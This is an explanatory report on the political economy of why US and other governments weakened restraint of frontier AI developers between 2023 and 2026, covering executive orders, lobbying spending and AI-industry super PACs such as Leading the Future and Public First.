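# Why governments have been slow to restrain AI developers: explanations from political economy

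## What state restraint of AI developers is, and how it weakened

State restraint of AI developers is binding action, at any level of government, that can delay, stop or place conditions on the development or release of an advanced AI model. It concerns frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose models; the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In 2023 several governments spoke of restraining these companies. By 2025 their priorities had shifted to economic growth and staying ahead of rivals, although the models had become far more capable. Political economy, the study of how economic interests and political institutions affect each other, offers several explanations for the change, which differ on what would have to happen before restraint could return. The United States matters most because most of the leading developers are there.

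### The forms restraint can take

Governments have five main ways to restrain a developer. The mildest is a disclosure duty, which requires a developer to tell officials what it is training, how it protects the finished model from theft, or what its safety tests found. Once it has reported, the developer can go ahead as planned, so a disclosure duty alone does not meet the definition of restraint. It still matters because officials cannot hold back a model they do not know about. Until recently, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), governments learned of new cutting-edge models only from public announcements or from companies that chose to notify them early.

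Whether testing before release counts as state restraint depends on who decides what happens after a bad result. *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Schuett and Trager's summary of a 2023 white paper, proposed that developers check their models for dangerous capabilities, such as designing chemical weapons or evading human control, and that outside experts examine the results. The findings would determine whether a company could release the model freely, could release it only with safeguards, or had to withhold it until the risk had fallen. If the company tests voluntarily and also decides how to respond to the results, the government has not restrained it.

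Under a licensing system, a developer needs officials' permission before releasing a model or, in a stricter version, before training it. Anderljung and colleagues thought licensing might be appropriate for frontier models but left open whether it was warranted or feasible at the time. Some of the white paper's co-authors worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, so the idea had at least some support inside the industry in 2023.

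Courts impose liability after harm has occurred. A developer that expects to pay heavy damages may delay a release or add safeguards, but no official makes that decision, and the threat weakens when the possible harm exceeds what the company could pay.

Governments can also limit the specialized chips and data centers that developers need for training. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes a scheme in which developers would have to accept oversight to get the latest chips, so that only those who did could train the riskiest systems. The rules would apply above a threshold of computing power, which officials would raise over time so that the rules covered only a few frontier systems. A county that refuses a permit for a data center also limits computing power, though more crudely, and usually because of concerns about electricity or water.

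Restraint is weak when a government has only disclosure rules and voluntary testing, or lacks even those. It is strong when officials can refuse to let a developer proceed, using licenses, limits on computing power, or mandatory tests with consequences. Liability falls somewhere in between because its strength depends on what courts award.

### From 2023 to 2025

Government interest in restraint peaked in 2023, but even then produced little binding law in the United States. In July of that year, President Joe Biden's White House obtained voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised, among other things, to test the security of their models before release, share information about managing risks and invest in cybersecurity, according to *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) by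 the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group. Many observers saw this as a first step. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wrote in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) that the step "must lead towards future binding regulations."

Part of a binding regime did follow. On October 30, 2023, Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which the Federal Register published as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Its firmest provision relied on the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense. Biden told the Secretary of Commerce to make developers of potentially dangerous models report:

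- their training activities and plans, and how they secured the training process;
- who held the model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine its outputs) and how the company protected them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, and any measures the company had taken in response.

Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them. Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, the reporting duty covered any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> if the training data were mainly biological sequences. These thresholds did not cap computing power, and the reporting provisions gave officials no power to delay or forbid a model. A developer whose tests went badly could still release the model after reporting the result. The firmest federal rule on frontier developers in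 2023 was therefore a disclosure duty, which is at the weak end of the range.

President Donald Trump rescinded Biden's order on January 20, 2025, the first day of the new term (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Within days Trump signed a replacement, Executive Order 14179, which makes it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2025). The new order required officials to review all agency actions taken under Biden's order and suspend, revise or rescind any that hindered that policy. It also gave them 180 days to write an action plan.

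The tone also changed outside the United States. Britain hosted an international AI Safety Summit in November 2023, and South Korea hosted a second summit in May 2024. The third, held in Paris on February 10 and 11, 2025, was the AI Action Summit, and "action" meant adoption and investment. The French government announced commitments to invest more than €109 billion, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Vice President JD Vance told the audience that the subject was AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that nobody would win the future by "hand-wringing about safety," according to The Spectator's transcript, *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*.

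Sixty-one countries and regional blocs signed the final declaration, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. CSIS reports that the Americans disliked its emphasis on multilateralism, inclusivity and the environment, while a British spokesperson complained that it did too little on national security and lacked practical clarity about global governance. Neither objection clearly amounts to a retreat from safety. The declaration contained few concrete commitments, and signing it would not have restrained any developer. The Paris summit is good evidence that priorities had changed, but it does little to show that any government had given up a power it previously held.

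The US plan, annotated by researchers in CNAS's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), came out on July 23, 2025. In it, the administration complained that Biden's order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime," which suggests it objected largely to what a reporting duty might grow into. The plan told agencies to find and repeal rules that unnecessarily hindered AI, to review investigations by the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, for theories of liability that unduly burdened AI, and to consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI-related federal money. Earlier that month, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which would have been a form of preemption, meaning a federal rule that overrides state laws on the same subject.

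The retreat was partial. In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, Bullock (2025) of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, listed the plan's section on federal evaluation of national security risks in frontier models first among the recommendations worth welcoming. The Congressional Research Service describes an apparent shift of concern from AI safety (making models behave as people intend) to AI security (protecting against threats such as cyberattacks). Voluntary testing survived this shift, but the duty to report did not. The legal loss was modest, since the duty had never let officials stop anything. The expectation that binding rules would come next probably mattered more, and it also disappeared. In 2026 the administration began to intervene in the affairs of particular companies, as Axios described in *Trump's shadow AI policy*. That November, Democrats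 won both chambers of Congress, as Bracy (2026) reported in *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny*.

### How business influences government

An explanation must therefore cover both why the government never turned the promises of 2023 into a power to hold back a model and why it withdrew even the reporting duty. Many explanations start from the influence of business, which political scientists divide into instrumental and structural power.

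Instrumental power is the influence a business gets by acting on politics, for example through lobbying or donations. Companies used it when the European Union was writing its AI Act, pressing for a higher threshold of computing power so that fewer models would count as advanced. In American elections, businesses can use it through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate their spending with candidates.

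Structural power is the influence a business has because officials fear what will happen to the economy if it invests less, even if it asks for nothing. *Behind Structural Power Lies Structuring Power* (Farrell and Newman 2016) traces the idea to the political scientist Charles Lindblom. Businesses decide where capital goes in a capitalist economy, so politicians have to pay attention to those decisions. For example, a town that has lost its factories may be offered a data center. In a conversation published as *Considering Trump’s AI Plan and the Future It Portends* (Hendrix 2025), Ryan Gerety, director of the Athena Coalition, an advocacy group critical of the industry, argued that officials who accept such offers are often not selling out the public. They need the tax revenue and the construction jobs, even if the finished building employs perhaps twenty people. The companies also ask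 for tax breaks, which is instrumental power, but the town's budget shortfall would put pressure on officials even without lobbying.

The two kinds of power reinforce each other. Fairfield (2016), in *Structural Power in Latin America*, points out that business has structural power over a reform only if officials fear the reform will hurt investment. Lobbyists and media campaigns can create or increase that fear. In Chile in 2014, President Michelle Bachelet proposed a tax reform aimed at the wealthiest. Business owners warned of lower investment and higher unemployment, and the government gave way on core parts of the bill.

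The same case also shows a limit to business power. Chilean business had long held what Fairfield calls an implicit veto over tax policy, until mass student protests in 2011 and 2012 broke it. The protests made the issue more salient, meaning that voters paid more attention to it. When salience is high, politicians may follow voters over business. In Chile the pressure eased once the bill was under negotiation, and business then won its concessions.

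Critics of AI policy often speak of regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators serve the regulated industry instead of the public. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes the economist George Stigler's classic statement that, as a rule, "regulation is acquired by the industry." Stigler had in mind rules that protect established firms from newcomers. A license that only the largest AI companies could afford would be an example. But capture can also produce weak rules or none. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. They found that the majority worried more about regulation being too weak than about it shutting out competitors.

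Most of those experts did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI was captured at that point. The interviews took place a year before Trump repealed Biden's order, so they cannot settle whether the repeal was capture. Capture is also a hard concept to apply. Wei and colleagues require both an outcome against the public interest and industry influence that caused it, and their interviewees named 14 different goals that AI regulation should serve. It is much easier to establish whether restraint is weak than whether an industry has captured the people who decide on it.

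### What a good explanation has to predict

Inaction is easy to explain after the fact, as the Action Plan illustrates. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, noted in the conversation with Hendrix that a venture capitalist and a former AI company executive helped write the plan, which fits an explanation based on industry influence. But the administration also promised high-paying construction jobs, described a race for global dominance, and said it was too early to "smother" AI in bureaucracy. Each of those passages fits a different explanation, and the document cannot show which consideration influenced the government.

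Scholars of business power have faced this difficulty before. Culpepper (2015) observed in *Structural power and political science in the post-crisis era* that earlier work stressed the state's dependence on owners of capital and then struggled to explain how often business loses political battles. A theory based only on the industry's power can explain why bills to restrain it fail, but not why some pass. An explanation of weak restraint is useful if it predicts when governments act and when they do not.

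Five explanations are worth testing this way. The first is industry lobbying, in which companies obtain weak rules by supplying officials with arguments, expertise and personal contacts. Companies should then lose more often when they disagree among themselves or when voters are paying attention. The second is election spending, which makes legislators fear a well-funded opponent, so those in safe seats should be freer to vote for restraint than those in close races. The third is economic dependence. Officials hold back to protect investment, jobs and tax revenue, and should act where a rule does not seem to threaten these. The fourth is competition with China. Governments spare their own developers as long as they believe that slowing them would give China the lead, but the same motive should make governments willing to restrict what those companies sell to China. The fifth, a rival to the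 others, gives more weight to beliefs and institutions than to interests. Officials hold back because they doubt the danger or because lawmaking gives opponents many chances to block a bill, and they should act when events change their minds and somebody has the authority to act alone.

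## Industry lobbying as an explanation

AI companies have a strong interest in avoiding restraint, and they can afford to lobby officials regularly. Most members of the public have a much smaller stake and no lobbyist. The lobbying explanation is that officials held back because the companies had organized and the public mostly had not. Two economists developed the theory behind this explanation decades before anyone tried to regulate AI.

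### Why a few companies can outweigh the public

Mancur Olson, in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), asked why some groups organize to influence policy while much larger ones do not. A favorable policy benefits everyone in a group, including those who did nothing to obtain it, so each member has a reason to let the others pay. Suppose a policy is worth *V* to the whole group, one member receives a share *s* of that value, and the campaign for the policy costs *C*. That member will pay the full cost if *sV* is greater than *C*.

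This favors companies, as a hypothetical example shows. If blocking a licensing law would save three AI developers $3 billion, or about $1 billion each, any one of them could sensibly spend $10 million on lobbyists even if the other two spent nothing. If the same law would reduce risks to the public by an amount worth $10 billion, each of roughly 330 million Americans would gain about $30, too little to justify hiring a lobbyist. Olson thought large groups could still organize if they offered members something that outsiders did not get, or if they could compel people to contribute, as some unions do.

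In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that politicians give industries subsidies or protection from new competitors in return for help winning votes and raising money. Few voters learn enough about any one rule to punish politicians for it. Stigler tested his theory on the weight limits that US states set for trucks in the early 1930s. States tended to allow heavier trucks where farmers owned many trucks, and where railroads hauled freight over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks.

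Both strict licensing and the lack of it can count as favors to the industry, so the theory predicts nothing about AI until someone establishes what the companies wanted.

Olson's argument also implies that AI companies should have a harder time against other small, well-organized groups. Copyright is the obvious case, because record labels and publishers know exactly what they stand to lose. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*, the Recording Industry Association of America paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025, about as much as the chipmaker Nvidia did. A songwriters' and publishers' society paid more than Apple or Anthropic. The recording association's chairman thought that the administration's position had changed a great deal between May and December, although he has an interest in believing that his group's lobbying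 worked. No comparable industry stands to lose if a developer releases a frontier model without testing it, because the risk of a catastrophe falls on everybody. Safety rules should therefore be the kind of policy that AI companies can most easily block by lobbying.

### How companies reach officials

The most direct way for AI companies to lobby is to meet with officials. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that between April and June 2026, Anthropic's lobbyists met lawmakers in both chambers of Congress and officials at the White House, the Commerce Department and the Treasury. Bigger companies can lobby more offices. Issue One, an advocacy group that wants to reduce the influence of money in politics, counted 324 lobbyists working that quarter for Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, or about three for every five members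 of Congress (*Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day*, 2026). Some executives can also advise the government directly. The administration appointed Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang, Oracle's Larry Ellison and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen to an advisory council on AI.

Lobbyists also propose wording for legislation. Issue One reports that Meta tried behind the scenes to add a clause to the Kids Online Safety Act, a Senate bill, that would have given the industry complete immunity from claims about children's safety and privacy. This example concerns social media more than frontier models, but a clause like that could determine what a law does while attracting little notice.

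Developers' expertise may matter more than their access to officials. An official drafting a rule for frontier models has to know what the models can do, how reliable the safety tests are and what compliance would cost, and the developers know most about all of these. Scholars call it information capture when regulated companies supply so much technical material that they gain control over the decision. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in public comments submitted to federal agencies. They collected 2,664 substantive comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI, then used language models to extract and classify the sources each comment cited.

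The results do not fit the theory well. In comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. Tran and colleagues found little support for the view that companies capture regulators through public comments alone. However, the study did not cover meetings, where a company would probably present confidential test results because anyone can read a public comment.

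A company that hires a former official gains contacts and a sense of how decisions are made, and an official who hopes for such a job may go easy on the industry. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, give the example of Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs who became a shareholder in and adviser to the AI developer Mistral. In the United States, Andreessen advises President Trump while running a firm that invests in AI. Oprysko (2026), in *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech*, notes that Anthropic hired Ballard Partners, a lobbying firm with ties to Trump. These cases show that companies have opportunities for influence, but it is much harder to identify a decision that these ties changed.

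Research funding influences policy more slowly. AI companies pay for doctoral programs, employ scholars who also hold university posts, and sponsor academic conferences, including the one where Birhane and colleagues presented their own paper. They also control much of the data and computing power that researchers need, so an academic who publishes unwelcome findings may risk losing funding or access. If company money affects which questions researchers study, it can affect what officials later hear from supposedly independent experts.

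Companies also try to influence how people describe the policy choice, for example as one between innovation and regulation. Journalists may help without intending to. Birhane and colleagues cite an analysis of the New York Times in which 67% of quotations came from representatives of technology companies and 6% from civil society.

The 17 experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed in early 2024 also judged which of these channels mattered. Fifteen named agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems officials consider. Thirteen named advocacy, which includes ordinary lobbying, and ten named influence over academic research. Experts may notice an industry's efforts more easily than the effects of those efforts. But if the interviewees were right, the spending that companies must disclose accounts for only part of their influence, and perhaps not the largest part.

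### What the spending figures cover

US law requires lobbyists to report their federal work every quarter. The reports list the subjects of the lobbying and one total amount, but they don't divide the money by subject, so outsiders can only estimate how much a company spent lobbying on AI.

One way to measure AI lobbying is to add up the fees that clients paid to outside lobbying firms on reports that mention AI. Bloomberg Government counted almost $130 million for 2025, including $37.2 million in the fourth quarter, 38% more than a year earlier. This method leaves out companies' in-house lobbyists. It also counts the whole fee when AI was only one of several subjects, and the search terms included robotics and self-driving cars. Oprysko reported more than $53 million for the first quarter of 2026, a rise of 36%. That implies about $39 million for the first quarter of 2025, more than the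 fourth-quarter figure that Bloomberg Government called a record, so the two totals should not be treated as one series. Spending has clearly risen, but its exact level is uncertain.

Much of this lobbying money had nothing to do with opposing restraint. Coretsu, a startup that wanted to sell AI tools to the government, paid outside firms $610,000 in early 2026, more than any other client except Microsoft. More than 3,500 people, a quarter of all federal lobbyists, reported working on AI at least once in 2025, according to Public Citizen's *One in Four Federal Lobbyists Now Work on AI*. Only 30% of them represented software and services companies. The rest represented health care, media, finance, defense and almost every other part of the economy.

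The second method is to count everything each company spends on federal lobbying, whatever the subject. By this measure, 11 large technology companies spent more than $105 million in 2025, according to Sludge (2026), a news site that covers money in politics. The table's annual totals come from *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, Particle's *Report Finds Big Tech Spent Record $71 Million on Lobbying in 2025* and Axios, and its quarterly figures come from Axios and Issue One. Some of the subjects come from Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026).

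| Company | All federal lobbying, 2025 | April to June 2026 | Some subjects disclosed in the first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $26.3 million | $6.0 million | Children's online safety, privacy, AI transparency, energy |
| Google | $13.1 million (parent company Alphabet) | $3.6 million | Children's online safety, copyright, chips, worker training |
| Microsoft | $9.4 million | $2.7 million | AI in education, tax, digital trade, copyright |
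| Nvidia | $4.9 million | $1.3 million | Export controls |
| Anthropic | $3.1 million | $2.0 million | Export controls, AI safety standards, military procurement |
| OpenAI | Just under $3 million | $1.2 million | Copyright, cloud computing, cybersecurity, privacy |

The companies at the top of the table have many interests besides AI, and Meta's lobbyists seem to have spent a good deal of time on children's safety, judging by the subjects of their lobbying. OpenAI and Anthropic sell little except AI, so their totals, which have grown fastest, are a better guide to lobbying by frontier developers. Between the first quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic's spending rose from $360,000 to $1.6 million and OpenAI's from $560,000 to $1 million. Issue One found that combined spending by the whole group of 11 companies and their trade associations rose by only 10% between the first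 half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, to $41.8 million.

The most recent reports, for July to September 2026, continue the pattern. Meta again spent the most among the large technology companies, at $5.9 million (Gold 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 61% more than a year before, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, from the news division of POGO, a government watchdog. POGO seems to count differently from Issue One, since its growth rate implies about $6.1 million for the previous quarter, while the totals in the table come to about $4.4 million.

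Most of the growth in lobbying budgets at OpenAI and Anthropic, the two best-known developers, seems to have come after the government retreated from restraint, so the timing does not support the view that this growth caused the retreat. Trump withdrew the reporting duty in January 2025, and the two companies together spent less than $1 million on lobbying in that entire quarter. Larger companies were already spending far more, and investors such as Andreessen had direct access to Trump, so the industry as a whole may still have influenced the decision.

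Some of the lobbying spending was also a response to disputes with the government. Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models in early 2026, and its lobbyists discussed procurement and acceptable use with lawmakers. In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic, and the company took its newest models offline. Companies hire lobbyists when they are under threat, so high spending may be a sign that a company is losing. This makes it hard to infer influence from the amounts spent.

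### Whether lobbying changed the outcome

The study by Birhane and colleagues is the broadest attempt to document the industry's influence. They listed 27 mechanisms, in five categories, through which companies might capture regulation, then marked every instance in 100 news articles. They used 25 of the articles to check the list and the other 75, all from Reuters, to measure how common each mechanism was. They found 249 instances. The two most frequent categories were influence over public debate and what they call "elusion of law," which covers violations and disputed readings of antitrust, privacy, copyright and labor law. The most common justifications were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest is at stake.

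The number 249 is not proof that lobbying changed any decision. Reporters write about conflicts and scandals, so they may cover a failed public campaign many times and never report a private conversation that ended a proposal. An article can describe what a company asked for without establishing why an official agreed, or whether the official would have done the same anyway. Violating copyright law is also different from persuading officials to weaken it. Birhane and colleagues state that they did not try to measure how far capture occurs, and their list is more useful as a guide to where influence might be found.

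Another approach is to compare what companies asked for with what the government did. In February 2025 the White House invited suggestions for its AI Action Plan and received 10,068 responses. In *The People Have Spoken*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) closely read 45 responses from technology companies, venture capital firms, trade groups, universities and advocacy organizations. They also used a language model to sort the full set by type of sender and by outlook, with labels such as "accelerationist" and "safety advocate." Industry generally wanted American leadership, few new rules and federal preemption of state laws, while civil society groups put more weight on accountability and reducing harm.

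For the automated sorting, Carvão and colleagues told the model to count all trade associations as civil society, even those that represent technology companies. This probably makes industry and civil society look closer than they were. The close reading treated industry associations as a separate group, so it is the better evidence of what industry wanted.

The plan released in July did resemble the industry's requests. The study, published in June, could not test whether the requests caused the resemblance, and the timing makes that doubtful. Before the White House asked for suggestions, Trump's January 2025 order had made AI dominance the goal and directed officials to remove whatever hindered it. The companies may have been telling the administration what it wanted to hear. They may equally have persuaded Trump's advisers during the 2024 campaign, in which case the written responses came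 too late to show that influence.

Research on other industries offers a better test, since political scientists have been able to follow many issues to their conclusion. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues, examined 98 issues on which organizations had lobbied in Washington, including many that few voters had heard of, and recorded who wanted what and who won. About 60% of the campaigns for change failed. Differences in resources, such as money and staff, explained less than 5% of the difference between success and failure. One reason was that rich and poor organizations joined the same coalitions, so the sides were often evenly matched.

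Studies of federal rulemaking have also produced mixed results. According to Tran and colleagues, early studies found little evidence that business had disproportionate influence, but later studies with more data found that it did. A recent analysis of 854 rules found that about two-thirds of the time when agencies cited a comment, they did not change the binding text.

Defenders of the lobbying explanation can accept most of these findings. Baumgartner and colleagues also found that the side defending existing policy had a large advantage. A bill has to pass committees and both chambers and then get the president's signature, while its opponents need to stop it only once. Existing policy may itself reflect the past influence of wealthy groups, so spending can appear to have no effect in a study of attempted changes even where business has already won most of what it wants. The United States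 had no binding restraint on frontier models when the debate began, so companies that opposed restraint only had to preserve existing policy, which is where lobbying is most effective.

Evenly matched coalitions may also be rarer in AI. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, a nonprofit that favors regulation, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation." That is an exaggeration, as Anthropic's lobbying shows, but advocates of safety rules, unlike opponents of weaker copyright, have no industry of their own to draw on.

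The advantage of existing policy also makes the lobbying explanation harder to confirm. Members of the current Congress have introduced at least 99 bills about AI, about half of them aimed at reducing harms, according to a count that POGO cites. Most bills on any subject fail, so Congress might well have passed none of these even if the companies had employed no lobbyists. But a preference for existing policy cannot explain why the government withdrew Biden's reporting duty, which was itself existing policy by January 2025. A president can revoke an order with a signature, which made the duty easy to remove but doesn't explain why anyone wanted to remove it.

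### Companies that want different things

Companies in the industry have different interests. In the responses to the White House, Carvão and colleagues found that older suppliers of business software and equipment often presented themselves as advocates of responsible AI, while frontier developers and internet platforms tended to favor speed. Hardly anyone in the industry argued for safety measures, though Anthropic was a notable exception.

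Lobbying reports name a subject without giving the company's position on it, so the entry for "AI safety standards" in Anthropic's report could in principle mean opposition. The company's public statements suggest support. Its chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) that he had advocated AI regulation for years, including in testimony to the Senate in 2023. Anthropic has also supported tighter export controls on advanced chips to China. Nvidia wanted to sell those chips there and won the administration's approval, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts*.

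Anthropic spent more on lobbying than OpenAI in each of the first two quarters of 2026 and got little sympathy from the White House. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became a White House adviser, had accused the company of employing liberals to "lobby for the old Biden AI agenda," according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*. This is a problem for any account in which money buys policy. The administration seems to have listened to companies when they asked for what it already favored. A defender of such accounts could answer that most of the industry wanted light rules and had more money behind it than Anthropic did.

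The lobbying explanation became harder to defend in the autumn of 2026. In September, Amodei called for developers to slow the pace at which they improve their models, so that work on preventing harm could keep up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favorably (Karpf, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, 2026). OpenAI's policy chief disclosed that the company had been talking to Anthropic and Google for several weeks (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026). Competitors who agree to hold back a product risk breaking antitrust law, so AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption. The administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging," an attempt by leading companies to keep out rivals (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

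Critics of the industry were suspicious too, and *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request a ruse. An agreement among leading companies to limit their output, with the government's permission, is close to what Stigler's 1971 theory predicts an industry will seek. Such an agreement would not have been state restraint, because the companies would have set the pace themselves. But the theory also predicts that politicians will grant such favors. Several of the richest companies in the country wanted this one at a time of record lobbying, and the administration still rebuffed them.

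## Election spending as an explanation

Like lobbying, election spending can influence officials already in office, but it does so through their wish to be re-elected. According to this explanation, legislators who might have voted to restrain AI developers kept quiet because they had seen a rich industry attack someone else's campaign. The threat of such an attack can work even if the industry seldom carries it out, so it requires little spending and its effect is hard to measure.

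### The model borrowed from crypto

AI investors copied the method of Fairshake, a super PAC funded by cryptocurrency companies and their investors. In 2024 Fairshake spent $40 million to defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, $10 million against the Senate candidate Katie Porter and $2 million against Representative Jamaal Bowman of New York. All three lost. Piper (2026), in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC*, thinks this probably made many other candidates hesitate to propose rules for crypto. Brian Armstrong of the crypto exchange Coinbase, one of Fairshake's backers, encouraged that hesitation by saying that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career." White (2026) recalled his remark after the 2026 results, in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*. After the 2024 elections, Congress passed a major bill on stablecoins, crypto tokens that track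 the value of an ordinary currency.

An industry political committee first raises a fund so large that every legislator hears about it. It then spends heavily against a few of the industry's opponents. In most of the other races it enters, it gives smaller sums to candidates who are going to win anyway, which rewards friends and makes the committee look unbeatable.

A few attacks might be enough to deter legislators. Suppose a legislator is considering sponsoring a bill to license frontier models. The legislator believes there is a 20% chance that this will provoke an attack, and that an attack would lower the chance of winning the next election by 5 percentage points. The expected loss from sponsoring the bill is 0.20 × 5 = 1 point. If support from voters who like the bill would add only half a point, the legislator will probably drop it.

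Now suppose the committee attacks somebody else and does little harm, so the legislator decides that an attack would lose them only 1 point. The expected loss falls to 0.20 × 1 = 0.2 points, and the bill is worth sponsoring again. The legislator's belief about the damage has changed, while the committee's wealth and the chance of an attack are the same as before.

The largest AI committee raised about $75 million and spent about $8 million on its biggest attack, so it could afford nine attacks of that size in a Congress with 535 voting members. A typical member therefore has little to fear, and the threat must fall mainly on the few who lead on AI policy. Even a safe seat does not fully protect them, because a committee can attack them in the primary, where the party chooses its candidate.

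### The groups and their donors

Leading the Future, the largest of the AI networks, started in August 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that it had $100 million to support AI-friendly politicians in both parties. By April 2026 it had announced more than $140 million for itself and its affiliates, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Only about half of that appears in federal filings. Transformer's *Leading the Future* shows that the lead committee had reported raising $75.5 million by the end of March, about $75 million of it from four people. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman gave $12.5 million each. Outsiders cannot check the $140 million figure because one of the affiliates is a nonprofit that does not have to name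 its donors.

The network has one committee for Democrats, Think Big, and one for Republicans, American Mission. It explicitly follows Fairshake's model and shares a strategist with it, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of the writer Molly White's spending tracker. Its main aim is federal preemption of state AI laws. The network says it also wants guardrails, and Josh Vlasto, one of its leaders, told CNBC that it supported New York's AI safety law (*What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections*, 2026).

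Meta has concentrated on the states. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026) reports that Meta's committees were prepared to spend $65 million on state-level candidates in this election cycle, and that Meta joined Google in a $10 million committee for California's legislative races. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that a Meta-backed committee had put more than $1.2 million into Texas state races by the spring. The totals below cover federal races and exclude this money.

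The rival network, Public First, supports stronger safety rules and opposes preemption unless Congress puts adequate federal safeguards in place. Former members of Congress Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, lead it. Like Leading the Future, it has one super PAC for each party, Jobs and Democracy for Democrats and Defending Our Values for Republicans. Anthropic gave $40 million to the network's parent nonprofit, Public First Action. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to one of the super PACs, and several employees gave hundreds of thousands of dollars each.

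*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred recipients from spending its gifts on elections. The condition may not matter much, because a gift that pays for a nonprofit's other work frees the rest of its money for campaigns. Public First Action supplied about $15 million of the $20.7 million that Jobs and Democracy had raised by the end of September, according to Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC*. Critics have suggested that Anthropic is promoting rules that would help its own business.

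Two other groups entered the elections to oppose the industry. Two Democratic operatives founded Guardrails Alliance in June 2026. It draws on teachers' unions and technology workers, including current and former OpenAI employees. Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, and Karthik Ganapathy lead Tomorrow Together. In *The AI factions*, Gage (2026) calls both groups "AI populists" because they object mainly to who controls AI. They want to make the industry's money so unpopular that candidates will not want it.

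### The primary in New York's 12th district

The industry tested its threat on Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly who had sponsored the state's AI safety law. Bores was running for the Manhattan seat in Congress that Jerry Nadler was giving up. The district is safely Democratic, so the primary on June 23, 2026 would in effect decide the election. In November 2025, Leading the Future promised to stop Bores and to oppose other politicians who behaved the same way. It later supported the law, after the governor persuaded legislators to weaken it, but kept attacking Bores for having wanted a stronger version.

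Bores warned that the spending would deter other lawmakers from regulating AI, Newsday reported. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, said that these committees partly want to send "a signal to other politicians" (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*). Leading the Future's signal was that anyone who pushed for AI rules without the industry's input would become a target.

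The attack also drew support for Bores from groups that favored regulation, which spent about $19 million on his behalf, more than twice what Leading the Future spent against him. Bores finished a close second in a field of five. The winner, Micah Lasher, took 39% of the vote and had help from a $10 million contribution by Michael Bloomberg, a former mayor of New York City.

Lasher, the new nominee, was not an ally of the industry either. Lasher had co-sponsored the same AI safety law and, unlike Bores, supported a moratorium on new data centers. On election night Lasher told the two big AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you."

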